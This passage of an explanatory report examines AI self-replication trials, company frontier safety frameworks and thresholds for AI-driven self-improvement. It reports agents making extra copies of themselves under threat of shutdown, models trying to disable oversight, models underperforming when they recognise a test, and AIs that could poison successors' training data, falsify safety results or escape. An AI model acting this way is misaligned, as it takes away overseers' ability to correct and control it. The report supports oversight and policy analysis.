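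Comparisons between models need even more trials. Qwen scored 90 per cent and Llama 50, but a gap at least that wide would turn up about one time in seven if the two were equally good. The same problem will affect any check on Anthropic's forecast. If a small model succeeded in two of five trials in January, its interval would run from 5 to 85 per cent, which is too wide to show whether it had caught up with GLM-5.2.

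Trials are a better unit to count than machines. GLM-5.2 reached 39 out of 40 machines, but the eight machines in a trial were alike, and one agent handled all of them with one plan, so the 40 machines are not separate pieces of evidence.

Five failures in a row don't show that a model lacks the ability being tested, because a model with a true success rate of 45 per cent would fail all five trials in about one experiment in 20. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 5 per cent, a tester needs 59 trials without a success.

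These intervals describe only what would happen if Anthropic repeated the same test on the same open machines. They don't account for differences between the laboratory and the world. A thousand more trials would narrow the interval for GLM-5.2 but would not show how it would do on machines protected by a password.

### Whether a model would do it unasked

RepliBench and the Fudan trials are mainly tests of capability, because the researchers gave the agent the task. In a test of propensity, researchers give the agent some other job, make copying possible and perhaps convenient, and record whether the agent copies itself without being told to.

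The Shanghai AI Lab's slow-service test is of this kind. In the lab's 2025 report, most models did not cross its yellow line, but some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did.

*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) uses the same idea. Its researchers gave 21 models realistic jobs, such as spreading a changing workload across servers, and sometimes threatened the agent with termination. They measured how often an agent made more copies than the job required, and how many more. Under such pressure, more than half the models exceeded the researchers' chosen safety threshold of 0.5 on a combined risk score.

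That number is worrying, but it has at least two explanations. An agent may add too many copies to avoid being too slow for its users, as a cautious engineer does, or it may add them to survive a shutdown, which is a more serious problem. A tester could distinguish the two by running the same job with and without the threat of termination and comparing the number of extra copies. If the threat makes no difference, the agent is probably just wasteful, and a cap on copies would prevent most of the excess.

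Researchers disagree about how inclined models are to replicate. AISI pointed to experiments in which models tried to disable oversight or copy themselves elsewhere to achieve a goal they had been given, and suggested that lack of ability may prevent replication in the wild more than lack of motive does. Uuk and colleagues were more cautious because the two studies of self-preservation they reviewed relied on artificial crises, in which the models might have been playing a role or following instructions.

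A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. In RepliBench, this made some models look less capable than they were. In a propensity test, it could make a model look better behaved than it would be in ordinary use.

Tests can easily miss rare behaviour. Suppose an agent copies itself without permission in one job out of 1,000. A tester who runs 100 jobs has a 90 per cent chance of seeing nothing. A company whose customers give the agent a million jobs a day would have about 1,000 unauthorised copies a day. Testing before release can therefore find a strong tendency to replicate but can't rule out a weak one, so the company also has to watch for copies after release.

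### Checking a claim that a model "can self-replicate"

These questions apply to press reports, company safety reports and research papers. Answering them will often narrow a broad claim to one that the evidence supports.

- What did the agent copy? If it installed a different model, or a program that calls a model hosted elsewhere, the claim should say so.
- Where was the model that directed the work? If it ran on the researchers' own server, they could have stopped everything by switching that server off.
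- Did someone tell it to replicate? If so, the result is about capability, and it gives no rate at which the model would do so unasked.
- Which obstacles did the researchers remove? The usual ones are passwords, payment, identity checks, and people watching the network. Some are often missing in real life too, so it is worth asking how common the test conditions are.
- Did the copy go on to make another copy? A single copy shows much less than a chain in which each copy makes the next without outside help.
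- How long did the copies run, and did anyone try to remove them? A copy that lasted until the end of an afternoon's experiment is not evidence of persistence.
- How many trials were there, and how many attempts did each one allow? With ten trials or fewer, treat the percentage as a rough guide and work out the interval.
- If the model failed, did it try? Look for refusals, false claims of success and runs that ended early, and check whether newer models have come out since.
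- Has anyone without a stake in the result repeated it?

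## Tying test results to safeguards and stopping rules

In a frontier safety framework, a company sets out in advance what it will do if tests show that a model could help someone build a weapon. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first such policy that September. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included publishing a policy of this kind, and four more joined later. By December 2025 METR counted twelve published policies, so at least eight of the twenty companies had not published one.

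### From a threat to a decision

A framework starts from a threat model, an account of who might cause a disaster and how an AI model would help them. In its rules on biological weapons, for example, OpenAI considers a person with basic technical training who wants to make a known disease agent. A model reaches the company's High threshold if it gives such a person meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer. It reaches the next threshold, Critical, if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or if it can run the whole production process through connected equipment with no human involved.

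OpenAI begins with automated tests and decides beforehand which scores would suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. If the scores leave doubt, it can order slower and more expensive work, such as sessions with outside experts or studies in a real laboratory. A group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group then considers the scores, which are not binding, and judges whether the model has crossed the threshold.

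If the group rates the model High, staff list the ways the harm could happen and choose safeguards for each. For every route to misuse, they must show that users can't get the dangerous help out of the model, that monitors will catch them before they do unacceptable harm, or that only trustworthy people have access. The advisory group recommends release, more testing or better safeguards, and the chief executive or a deputy decides. OpenAI publishes its results and reasoning for major releases, and it reviews the framework at least once a year.

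Companies rarely say in numbers how well a safeguard has to work. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, revised in April 2026, does so for one set of dangerous biology questions. A model that Meta considers risky without safeguards should refuse or answer safely at least 80 per cent of the time, and at least 40 per cent of the time when testers use typical tricks to get round its refusals. A model could therefore pass even if it gave unsafe answers to 60 per cent of the questions when testers used those tricks. Meta calls the figures illustrative, says it may raise them for more capable models, and uses other evidence as well. Publishing them still lets outsiders dispute whether the standard is high enough, which is hard to do when a company says only that its safeguards must be "robust".

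### What the twelve policies had in common

METR's survey of December 2025 recorded which elements each policy contained.

| Element | Policies that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on release | 12 |
| Internal or external accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
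| A schedule for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Methods for drawing out a model's full ability | 7 |

All twelve companies described safeguards and a way to change their policies, but Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI gave no conditions for halting development. Such conditions matter because withholding a release does not prevent a model from being stolen during training or from causing harm while the company's own staff use it.

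The counts show only that a policy contains an element, and some of the elements are weak. For instance, NVIDIA is among the eight companies with conditions for halting development, but METR found no capability thresholds in NVIDIA's policy. Three of the largest developers have also published new versions of their policies since the survey.

### The current texts of four companies

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on 17 April 2026, and Meta's framework reached its second version on 7 April. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025.

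OpenAI wrote in that version that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached a Critical level. In a May 2026 companion document on its legal duties, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was about to release. It is unclear whether the expected update has appeared, and version 2 still seems to be the current text.

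| Company | What triggers action | Who decides | What must stop | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and an outside trust | Development and release of a "highly capable" model, in two situations that depend on rivals | No duty to delay if a close rival has weak safeguards |
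| OpenAI | High or Critical ability in biology and chemistry, hacking, or self-improvement | The chief executive or a deputy; the board can reverse the decision | Release at High and development at Critical, until safeguards are good enough | Safeguards may drop if a rival releases a similar model without them |
| Google DeepMind | Test results close to a Critical Capability Level, or a lower "tracked" level | An internal governance function | External release until the risk is acceptable; development if security is inadequate | Rivals' models and security count towards what is acceptable |
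| Meta | A model that could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe through weapons, hacking or loss of control | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk | Release at High and development at Critical, until safeguards reduce the risk | At Critical, weight security only as far as is "commercially practicable" |

None of the four companies sets a threshold for self-replication. OpenAI keeps it as a Research Category, and Meta mentions it briefly among emerging threats that need more research before anyone can measure them.

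Google DeepMind's rules on further development are the loosest for misuse. If a model passes its threshold for helping with weapons or hacking, the company must reduce the risk of misuse to an acceptable level before releasing the model to outsiders. To use the model internally or continue training it, the company only has to meet the security condition. The reasoning is that outsiders can't misuse a model they can't reach, which is fair as long as nobody steals it. According to an outside summary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the company has raised its security standard for these risks to cover insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

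At its High level, Meta requires staff to protect model weights from theft and tampering, with no stated limit on the effort. Oddly, at the Critical level, where a theft would do more damage, it requires this only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable".

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all leave the final decision to people inside the company. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the advisory group for one-year terms and can act without waiting for its advice. Anthropic involves outsiders the most. The company publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must approve any outside experts who review them. The reviewers may publish criticism but can't block a release. Anthropic has to commission a full review only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important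 information, or when the trust requests one.

### The same hacking results under two frameworks

A company that tests a new model's hacking ability and gets three increasingly serious results would have different duties under Meta's framework than under OpenAI's.

| Result | Under Meta's framework | Under OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| The model solves 80 per cent of the easy puzzles in one category, with ten attempts at each | Provisionally High; no release until the company has run harder tests | The advisory group reviews the scores and may ask for deeper tests |
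| It breaks into a realistic company network without setting off an alarm, once in ten attempts | Probably High; no release without proven safeguards | High if the group thinks this would make attacks easier to scale up; safeguards before release and before large-scale internal use |
| Without human help, it finds unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and writes working attacks | At least High; development can continue unless the model also meets the separate test for Critical | Critical; development halts until the company has specified adequate safeguards |

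Meta deliberately set a low cut-off for the easy puzzles, 75 per cent in any category. Meta allows ten attempts, as UK AISI did in RepliBench, so a model that solved each puzzle on only 13 per cent of its attempts could be expected to reach the cut-off. Using a number is sensible here because reaching it only leads to harder tests. OpenAI also fixes cut-offs in advance but does not publish them in its framework.

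Meta's text is ambiguous about how to rate the break-in. The general rule reserves High for "reliable and consistent success" on difficult challenges, but the example that follows counts a single challenge that the model completes within ten attempts. Most people would not call a model that succeeds once in ten attempts reliable, so Meta's officers could defend either rating.

The rules differ most on the third result. It matches OpenAI's definition of Critical almost word for word, so OpenAI would have to stop developing the model. Under Meta's rules, one working attack on a critical flaw in popular software is enough to rate the model High, but attacks on more flaws do not automatically make it Critical. It is Critical only if further development could itself contribute to a catastrophe, or if the model makes possible an attack that nobody could otherwise carry out, with no adequate way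 to reduce the risk. If Meta's officers thought neither was true, the company could keep training the model while it prepared safeguards for release.

Meta's approach lets work continue when the only danger comes from releasing the model. But a model that can break into many well-defended systems might also escape the network where the company is training it, and OpenAI lists attacks on its own infrastructure among the risks at this level. For hacking, it therefore seems better to halt work based on the model's ability alone.

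OpenAI's halt lasts until the company has *specified* safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. A separate rule requires it to have adequate safeguards in place during development, so it can't continue just by writing a document. But the halt still has a weakness, because OpenAI writes the standard itself and nobody outside the company has to agree that it is high enough.

The framework also does not make clear what should happen when the tests are inconclusive, as they were for Astra in August. It requires extra safeguards for a model that OpenAI forecasts will become Critical, but requires a halt only when a model reaches that threshold. A drafter could close this gap by treating a threshold as crossed unless the company can show otherwise. Anthropic's 2024 policy did something similar by requiring staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold.

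Google DeepMind would have to reduce the risk before an external release and check its security before continuing development. Anthropic's current policy has no threshold for hacking, so none of the three results would by itself trigger a duty under its table of thresholds.

### Thresholds in words and in numbers

Most thresholds rely on words such as "meaningful", "significantly" and "substantially", which people can interpret differently in good faith. Suppose 2 in 100 novices could make a certain weapon with older tools, and 6 in 100 could with the help of a new model. One evaluator might point out that 94 still fail, and another that if ten people a year tried, the expected gap between successes would fall from five years to about 20 months. Both describe the same result, and the word "meaningful" doesn't specify which description to use.

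The wording on safeguards is just as loose. OpenAI promises to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which could mean reducing it to one in a hundred or one in a million. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from the website AI Lab Watch, says that version 2 is clearer than the first, but that its sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

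Companies can reasonably say in their defence that exact tests go out of date. Anthropic stopped writing fixed tests into its policy in 2024 because its most accurate ones were changing too often for the board to approve each in advance. Its current policy also replaces detailed lists of controls for future models with a call for a "strong argument" that the risk is low. Anthropic admits that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good argument.

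Anthropic (2026) reported in February that it was becoming harder to be confident that its models were below one of its thresholds for automated research, and that it had to rely on assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore promised to publish a report on the risk of sabotage for each future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. This is a useful response to a vague threshold, because the duty to publish no longer depends on deciding whether a model has crossed it.

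Fixed scores have a different problem, which is that they can be misleading. METR notes that xAI and Magic relied much more than the others on benchmark results, which are easy for an outsider to check. But a model can do well on a benchmark because it saw the answers in training, or badly because the testers set it up poorly. A numerical trigger for further investigation, like Meta's 75 per cent, avoids most of this problem. A false alarm leads to some extra testing, and the final decision can still take other evidence into account.

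### Tests that understate what a model can do

A framework can also fail if the tests miss one of the model's abilities. OpenAI treats the result of any one round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because users may later find better ways to get results from the same model. It therefore tests a version that almost never refuses requests, with the best supporting software it has.

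In 2024, Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy and found gaps in its tests. Some had left out basic techniques, such as giving the model several attempts and keeping the best answer, or having it reason step by step. Anthropic thought the tests were unlikely to have seriously underestimated the model's abilities. It also disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late. It then lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six so that staff would not have to rush.

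A safety margin can make up for some of this error. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold margin between current models and a dangerous level, measured roughly by the scale of training. The company dropped the figure in 2024 because the science of testing was not mature enough to support it. Google DeepMind instead uses "alert thresholds", set low enough to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. If a model sets off an alert but staff judge it still far from the critical level, they may move the alert threshold. That is sensible after a false alarm, but a company that did it repeatedly could use up its margin without breaking a rule. Publishing each change and the reason for it would make this easier to spot.

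How hard the testers need to try also depends on how Meta plans to release the model. If Meta plans to publish the weights, its testers must first train the model further on the dangerous subject, because anyone who downloads the weights could do the same. If customers can only use the model through Meta's own service, the testers concentrate on tricks those customers could try.

Models may also recognise a test and perform below their ability. OpenAI's answer is either to find a testing method that overcomes this or to assume the highest level of ability that the evidence allows. The second option might mean treating a harmless model as dangerous, but it gives the company a reason to improve its tests.

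### What Anthropic changed about pausing

In its first policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of risk, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. The 2024 version kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

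Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended that unconditional promise. Anthropic now separates its own plans, which don't depend on what its rivals do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. It says it can't commit to following those recommendations on its own.

What a company recommends for the industry can differ widely from what it plans to do itself. For models that could help a well-funded team develop new biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers protect their weights to roughly level 4 on a scale from RAND, a research organisation, that grades security by the strength of the attackers it can resist. Its own plan is to apply protections at least as strong as the ASL-3 protections it already uses for less dangerous models, and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats. Since May 2025, the ASL-3 security standard has not covered theft by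 sophisticated insiders.

Anthropic says the change responds to a collective action problem, because the danger to society depends on what every developer does. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, those others would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not yet happened but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

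It still promises to delay in two situations, both of which involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed its threshold for automated AI research:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
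- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument, it will delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

These promises don't cover the case that originally worried people most, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. They also don't cover a model that could help create new biological weapons but could not automate research. Anthropic may still pause in either case, but it is not obliged to. In April it added a statement that it was free to pause, and it says that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the promises don't cover.

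The policy makes it harder for the company to privately use rivals as an excuse for going ahead. If a comparison with other developers plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report. When the company thinks the risk from the whole industry is high, it must also explain what it knows about its competitors and what it has done to press for regulation.

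*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone involved in the policy, predicted that the move away from "hard commitments" would upset some people. Its author responds that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might do so if other developers did not make similar promises. The author thinks people were too quick to conclude that the company had bound itself irrevocably.

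That is a fair reading of the old text, but a commitment can be useful even if the company can abandon it. To abandon the old one, Anthropic had to announce and defend a new policy. Under the new policy, it could continue past a point where it would once have paused. It would have to explain its reasoning in a Risk Report, but it would not have to change the policy.

Every company can also use the collective action argument. If three companies each promise to pause only when the other two do, all three can keep their promises without ever pausing. Anthropic's preferred solution is for outside bodies to judge the safety arguments of all the leading developers. Until that happens, the dispute is about what a company would achieve by pausing alone. It might shame its rivals or prompt legislators to act, or it might just lose its lead. The 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research held, but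 few laboratories had the technique and their leading scientists had signed the letter calling for it.

### How the other companies treat careless rivals

OpenAI also has a clause about rivals, but it reverses the burden of proof. OpenAI's safeguards stay in force unless it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. Even then, it may relax them only if doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

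So OpenAI has to keep its safeguards when it doesn't know what a competitor is doing, whereas Anthropic's conditional promises to delay may never apply in that situation, because they require clear or strong evidence about competitors. Anthropic expects that it will often lack enough information and will have to use its judgement. OpenAI's version is better drafted for a company that wants its commitments to hold even when it is uncertain about competitors.

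The requirement to stay more protective than the rival would still let OpenAI weaken its safeguards a great deal. Suppose OpenAI's monitors stop 95 per cent of attempts to misuse a model, and a rival releases a similar model whose monitors stop 50 per cent. OpenAI could let its own figure fall to 51 per cent and still meet the requirement. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI could argue that it meets that condition too, because criminals would use the rival's model anyway.

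Google DeepMind has no special procedure for taking rivals' behaviour into account. When its staff judge whether the risk of misuse is acceptable, they may consider whether similar models are already available with few safeguards, because its own release would then probably add little danger. They can also accept security that matches what other developers use for comparable models. If every company did this, the industry would have no minimum standard. Google DeepMind's rule on misuse does not require it to announce that a rival's behaviour changed its decision, whereas OpenAI must announce this.

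Meta has no clause that lowers its safeguards in response to a rival. It compares each new model with similar ones, but it measures the threat of hacking against what attackers could do without frontier AI, so a competitor's careless release does not make Meta's own model look safer. As written, this is the strictest of the four positions. However, Meta also weighs a model's benefits against its risks, which leaves room to argue that a rival's release justifies weaker safeguards.

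### The power to rewrite the policy

A company can also avoid a rule by changing it. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Several of the changes made the policy stricter or clearer, such as one in April that gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. But in July the company loosened a rule on sharing these reports internally. The policy had required it to show the full reports to all staff with ordinary clearance. Now it must show the unredacted version to at least 200 employees, and the rest see a version with minimal redactions.

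In April, Meta changed its response to a Critical model from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". The two policies are closer than those labels suggest, because the old one called for a stop only if Meta could not reduce the risk, and the new one lets development continue only if Meta has reduced it. Meta also made it easier for a model to count as High or Critical. A model once had to "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and now in most cases it needs only to contribute substantially to one. But the new policy is looser in one respect, because it allows development to continue if risks are "within acceptable levels", a phrase that Meta can interpret for itself.

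The companies differ in who must agree to a change in their rules. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose it, and the board approves it after consulting the trust. At OpenAI, the advisory group recommends and the leadership decides. At Meta, the Director of Alignment and Risk and the Chief AI Officer, who apply the rules, also confirm changes to them.

Anthropic and Meta both publish logs of changes to their rules, which let readers compare versions, but Anthropic may publish a new version on the day it takes effect. NIH had a better process for its recombinant DNA rules: it published each proposed change at least 30 days before an open meeting. An AI company could give the same notice for any change that weakens a safeguard. It could also promise that the rules in force when it starts training a model will apply to that model until release, so that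 it could not loosen a threshold after a bad test result. Urgent changes that made the rules stricter could take effect immediately.

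## Setting limits on AI that develops AI

The Beijing red line of 2024 covered AI systems that improve themselves as well as those that copy themselves. Researchers call it recursive self-improvement (RSI) when AI systems build successive generations of more capable AI with little or no human help.

A copy of a model has the same abilities as the original, so a company that has tested one has largely tested them all. But tests of the old model may provide little information about a successor, which is a different system. The successor may also inherit faults. It doesn't automatically take over the old model's weights, but faults can still pass through the old model's work on its successor. Clymer, Duan and colleagues describe several routes in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025). An agent might plant harmful goals in the training data it writes, falsify the results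 of a safety experiment, or fail to report bad behaviour when grading another model.

Suppose each generation of AI has a 10 per cent chance of acquiring a serious fault that nobody notices. The chance of at least one such fault is 19 per cent after two generations and 47 per cent after six. The danger could be greater, because a faulty model might be worse at finding faults in its successor or less likely to report them. An article in the National Law Review cites an AI company's warning that such faults could become more frequent and harder to understand with each generation, until people lose control.

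The two dangers can also combine. Clymer and colleagues warn that escaped AI copies that kept improving might not become extremely dangerous until months or years later.

### The companies' thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all set thresholds for AI research done by AI. The table shows the threshold in Anthropic's 2024 policy and Google DeepMind's thresholds as of 2025.

| Threshold | What counts as reaching it | Compared with |
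|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Two years' worth of progress in one year, observed or projected | The average pace from early 2018 to early 2024 |
| OpenAI, High | The same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | The same researchers in 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical, first route | A "superhuman research-scientist agent" | Nothing stated |
| OpenAI, Critical, second route | A generational improvement in one-fifth of the time, "sustainably for several months" | Equivalent progress in 2024 |
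| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI progress substantially faster because developers have used the model | Historical rates |
| Google DeepMind, automation | A model that can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly the same total cost | The human team |

Anthropic measured progress in effective compute, which combines the computation used in training with the gains from better methods. It estimated that effective compute had previously grown roughly 35-fold a year on average. Doubling the pace therefore meant fitting two years' growth into one, an increase of 35 × 35, or about 1,000-fold.

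OpenAI gives the step from o1 to o3, two of its reasoning models, as an example of a generational improvement. Its example of the faster pace is one such improvement in four weeks, which implies that one took about 20 weeks in 2024. At the faster pace, six months would be enough for six generations.

Google DeepMind's automation level is the easiest of these to imagine testing, since someone could give a model a team's work and compare its results and cost with the team's. But the level requires a model that can replace any such team, so a model that could replace only most of them would not reach it. The acceleration level could apply much earlier, depending on how the company interprets "substantially".

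### How much progress comes before each rule applies

The essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the fivefold rule takes effect too late. Its author assumes that "several months" means six and that the pace of progress jumps straight from normal to fivefold and stays there. OpenAI's models would then make two and a half years' worth of progress at the 2024 pace before the rule applied, which the author rounds to about three.

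The delay would be longer if the acceleration were gradual. Suppose the pace starts at normal and rises by one multiple of normal every six months, and that a twofold rule and a fivefold rule each require six months at the stated pace.

| Half-year | Pace | Progress made, in years at the old pace | Total so far | Rule that applies at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1× | 0.5 | 0.5 | None |
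| Second | 2× | 1.0 | 1.5 | Twofold |
| Third | 3× | 1.5 | 3.0 | |
| Fourth | 4× | 2.0 | 5.0 | |
| Fifth | 5× | 2.5 | 7.5 | Fivefold |

The twofold rule would apply after one calendar year, with 1.5 years of progress made. The fivefold rule would apply 18 months later, after another six years of progress. Anthropic's actual definition covers a whole year, so on this path it would take effect after 15 months, with 2.25 years of progress made, unless Anthropic had projected the acceleration earlier.

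If the pace levelled off at fourfold, every calendar year would bring four years of progress and the fivefold rule would never apply. OpenAI might still have to act if it reached its High threshold, which requires safeguards but not a halt, or if it built a superhuman research scientist. The essay dismisses the superhuman-scientist trigger as too late to be useful but doesn't discuss the High threshold, and that omission makes OpenAI's framework look more permissive than it is.

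### The trouble with measuring the pace of progress

The companies chose different baselines, so one company's twofold speed-up can't be compared directly with another's fivefold one. Even a well-studied baseline is uncertain. The essay cites the research organisation Epoch AI's estimate of how quickly better methods reduce the computation needed to train a model, which has a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. If that is the time it takes for the requirement to halve, a measurement of 4.5 months next year could mean that the pace had tripled or that it hadn't changed.

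A measured speed-up also has to be due to AI. Suppose half of all progress comes from buying more chips and half from better methods. If AI agents triple the contribution of better methods, the total pace doubles. But it also doubles if investors pay for three times the growth in chips and AI contributes nothing. Clymer and colleagues suggest controlled trials, in which some employees work with AI agents and others without. These would give good evidence about particular tasks but miss delays elsewhere in the company, such as a queue for computing time.

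Outsiders can't do most of this work. In its June 2026 paper "When AI builds itself", Anthropic acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside the companies. According to the essay, OpenAI had outside evaluators for biology and hacking when it tested GPT-5.5, but none for self-improvement. So the company that would lose the most from a halt decides whether it has reached the threshold. Evaluators working inside the companies could help if they saw the research records as well as the finished model.

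The essay proposes a different trigger: a company would halt when an independent body judged that its model had reached a time horizon of two months on METR's tests. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. This trigger is much more definite than "generational improvement". But Anthropic reported that METR had put one of Anthropic's models at 16 hours or more, close to the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. Two months of full-time work is about 350 hours, so METR would need tasks more than twenty times as long before anyone could apply the rule.

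### How Claude can lead a quarter of the research without doubling the pace

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Claude did this work under human supervision. By May it was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems. Yet Anthropic had seen no sustained doubling of the pace of progress.

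These figures are compatible, because speeding up one part of a job leaves the rest as slow as before. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, and the parts have to follow one another, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Under Amdahl's law, which engineers first used for computers, the part of a job that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole job can go. If 26 per cent of the work took no time, the remaining 74 per cent would still limit the speed-up to 1/0.74, or about 1.35 times. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports this problem at Anthropic, where human review now holds up the code that Claude produces.

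The formula is only a rough guide here. Claude also helps with work that it doesn't lead. Anthropic counted shares of the work, which may differ from shares of the time. Some of what Claude leads may be experiments that nobody would otherwise have run. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led, so an independent count might give a different result.

A rule based on pace could still give late warning. Under the formula, the maximum speed-up is 1.35 times when AI does 26 per cent of the work instantly, 2 at 50 per cent, 4 at 75 per cent and 10 at 90 per cent. A company could therefore automate much of its research with little visible effect on its pace, and then speed up sharply as it automated the last few parts. The share of work that AI leads would give earlier warning, provided the company defined "leads" the same way in every report.

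### Four minimum safeguards

Clymer and colleagues tried to set deadlines for safeguards instead of conditions for a halt. Their paper came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants, and its 13 authors include researchers in China, the United States and Canada. Two of them, Xudong Pan and Min Yang, had worked on the Fudan self-replication trials.

The first deadline is the point at which AI agents automate most of a company's internal research and engineering. The paper defines this by asking which would hurt productivity more, giving up the agents or laying off half the engineers and researchers. If giving up the agents would be worse, the company has reached the threshold. By then, it should have two safeguards:

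- Its staff should thoroughly understand how it trains and tests its models and why it believes they are safe. They should not rely on AI to judge the safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust it.
- It should be able to detect agents that seriously misuse its computers, for example by starting a training run that nobody approved, and be ready to restrict them or shut them down.

The second deadline is the point at which agents could quickly bring an AI system to catastrophic abilities, meaning enough to kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions. "Quickly" means within about a year. The agents would have to manage it with less than 100 times the computation that leading developers use for training, and with help from no more than a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. Two more safeguards should be in place by then:

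- The company should rapidly tell its home government about any potentially catastrophic risk that arises from AI-accelerated research, including risks from models that it uses only internally.
- Its security should stop both well-funded attackers and its own AI systems from taking critical software such as the weights.

A company could reach the first deadline well before its pace doubled. If laying off half the staff would cut output by only 30 per cent, because the rest could still use all the chips, then agents that raise output by a little over 40 per cent would be enough to make up the loss. The first deadline is therefore a better early warning than either pace threshold, but the layoffs are hypothetical, so the company would have to estimate their effect.

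The second deadline is harder to apply because the paper proposes no metric for it and acknowledges that the world may never reach it. The paper describes both deadlines as "communication tools, not triggers for action". It also warns that most of the safeguards would take more than two years to prepare, so a company that waited for clear evidence would probably be late.

They also noted that nobody had settled what meaningful human approval would require, although the Beijing red line depends on it. The article in the National Law Review offers a partial answer, borrowed from financial regulation. A company would need documented human approval before a model could modify itself or build its successor, and a named senior person would answer for the system and have the power to pause it. A signature is easy to audit, but it protects against very little unless the signer understands what the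 agents did, which is why the first of the four safeguards matters most here.

### From a letter about pacing to a waiting period

On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison (2026). The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI.

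The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted by SmarterX. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi thinks this helped it attract so many signatories, because they didn't have to agree on how great the danger was or when to act. It also limits what they committed to, since a signatory who never thinks it is time to slow down would not be breaking any promise.

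OpenAI followed with a proposal for international technical standards, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, on 21 September. InfoCom, a Greek technology publication, gives the main elements:

- common measures of progress towards RSI;
- rules on human oversight that would trigger an immediate review;
- shared ways of classifying, tracking and reporting incidents.

Government AI safety institutes would help develop the standards, and each country would decide whether to write them into its law. OpenAI said the standards were not meant to create licensing, mandatory pre-release review or model approval. Two weeks earlier, however, Lehane (2026), writing for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, had called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, and for mandatory national safety rules.

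Common measures would solve part of the baseline problem and be useful even to governments that disagreed about everything else. But detecting a dangerous acceleration helps only if someone can act on it. In an earlier policy blueprint, OpenAI wanted CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to evaluate the most capable models and recommend safeguards, without the power to block a release, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*.

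OpenAI also says that "fully autonomous" RSI is not happening today and that nobody should pursue it until it can be done safely. Mint's *AI could become ‘a danger to people’* reports that some companies use the term RSI for any feedback from AI into better models, and others only for a process that runs without people. The word "fully" matters because a company could say that its process was not fully autonomous if one person still approved each step without understanding it.

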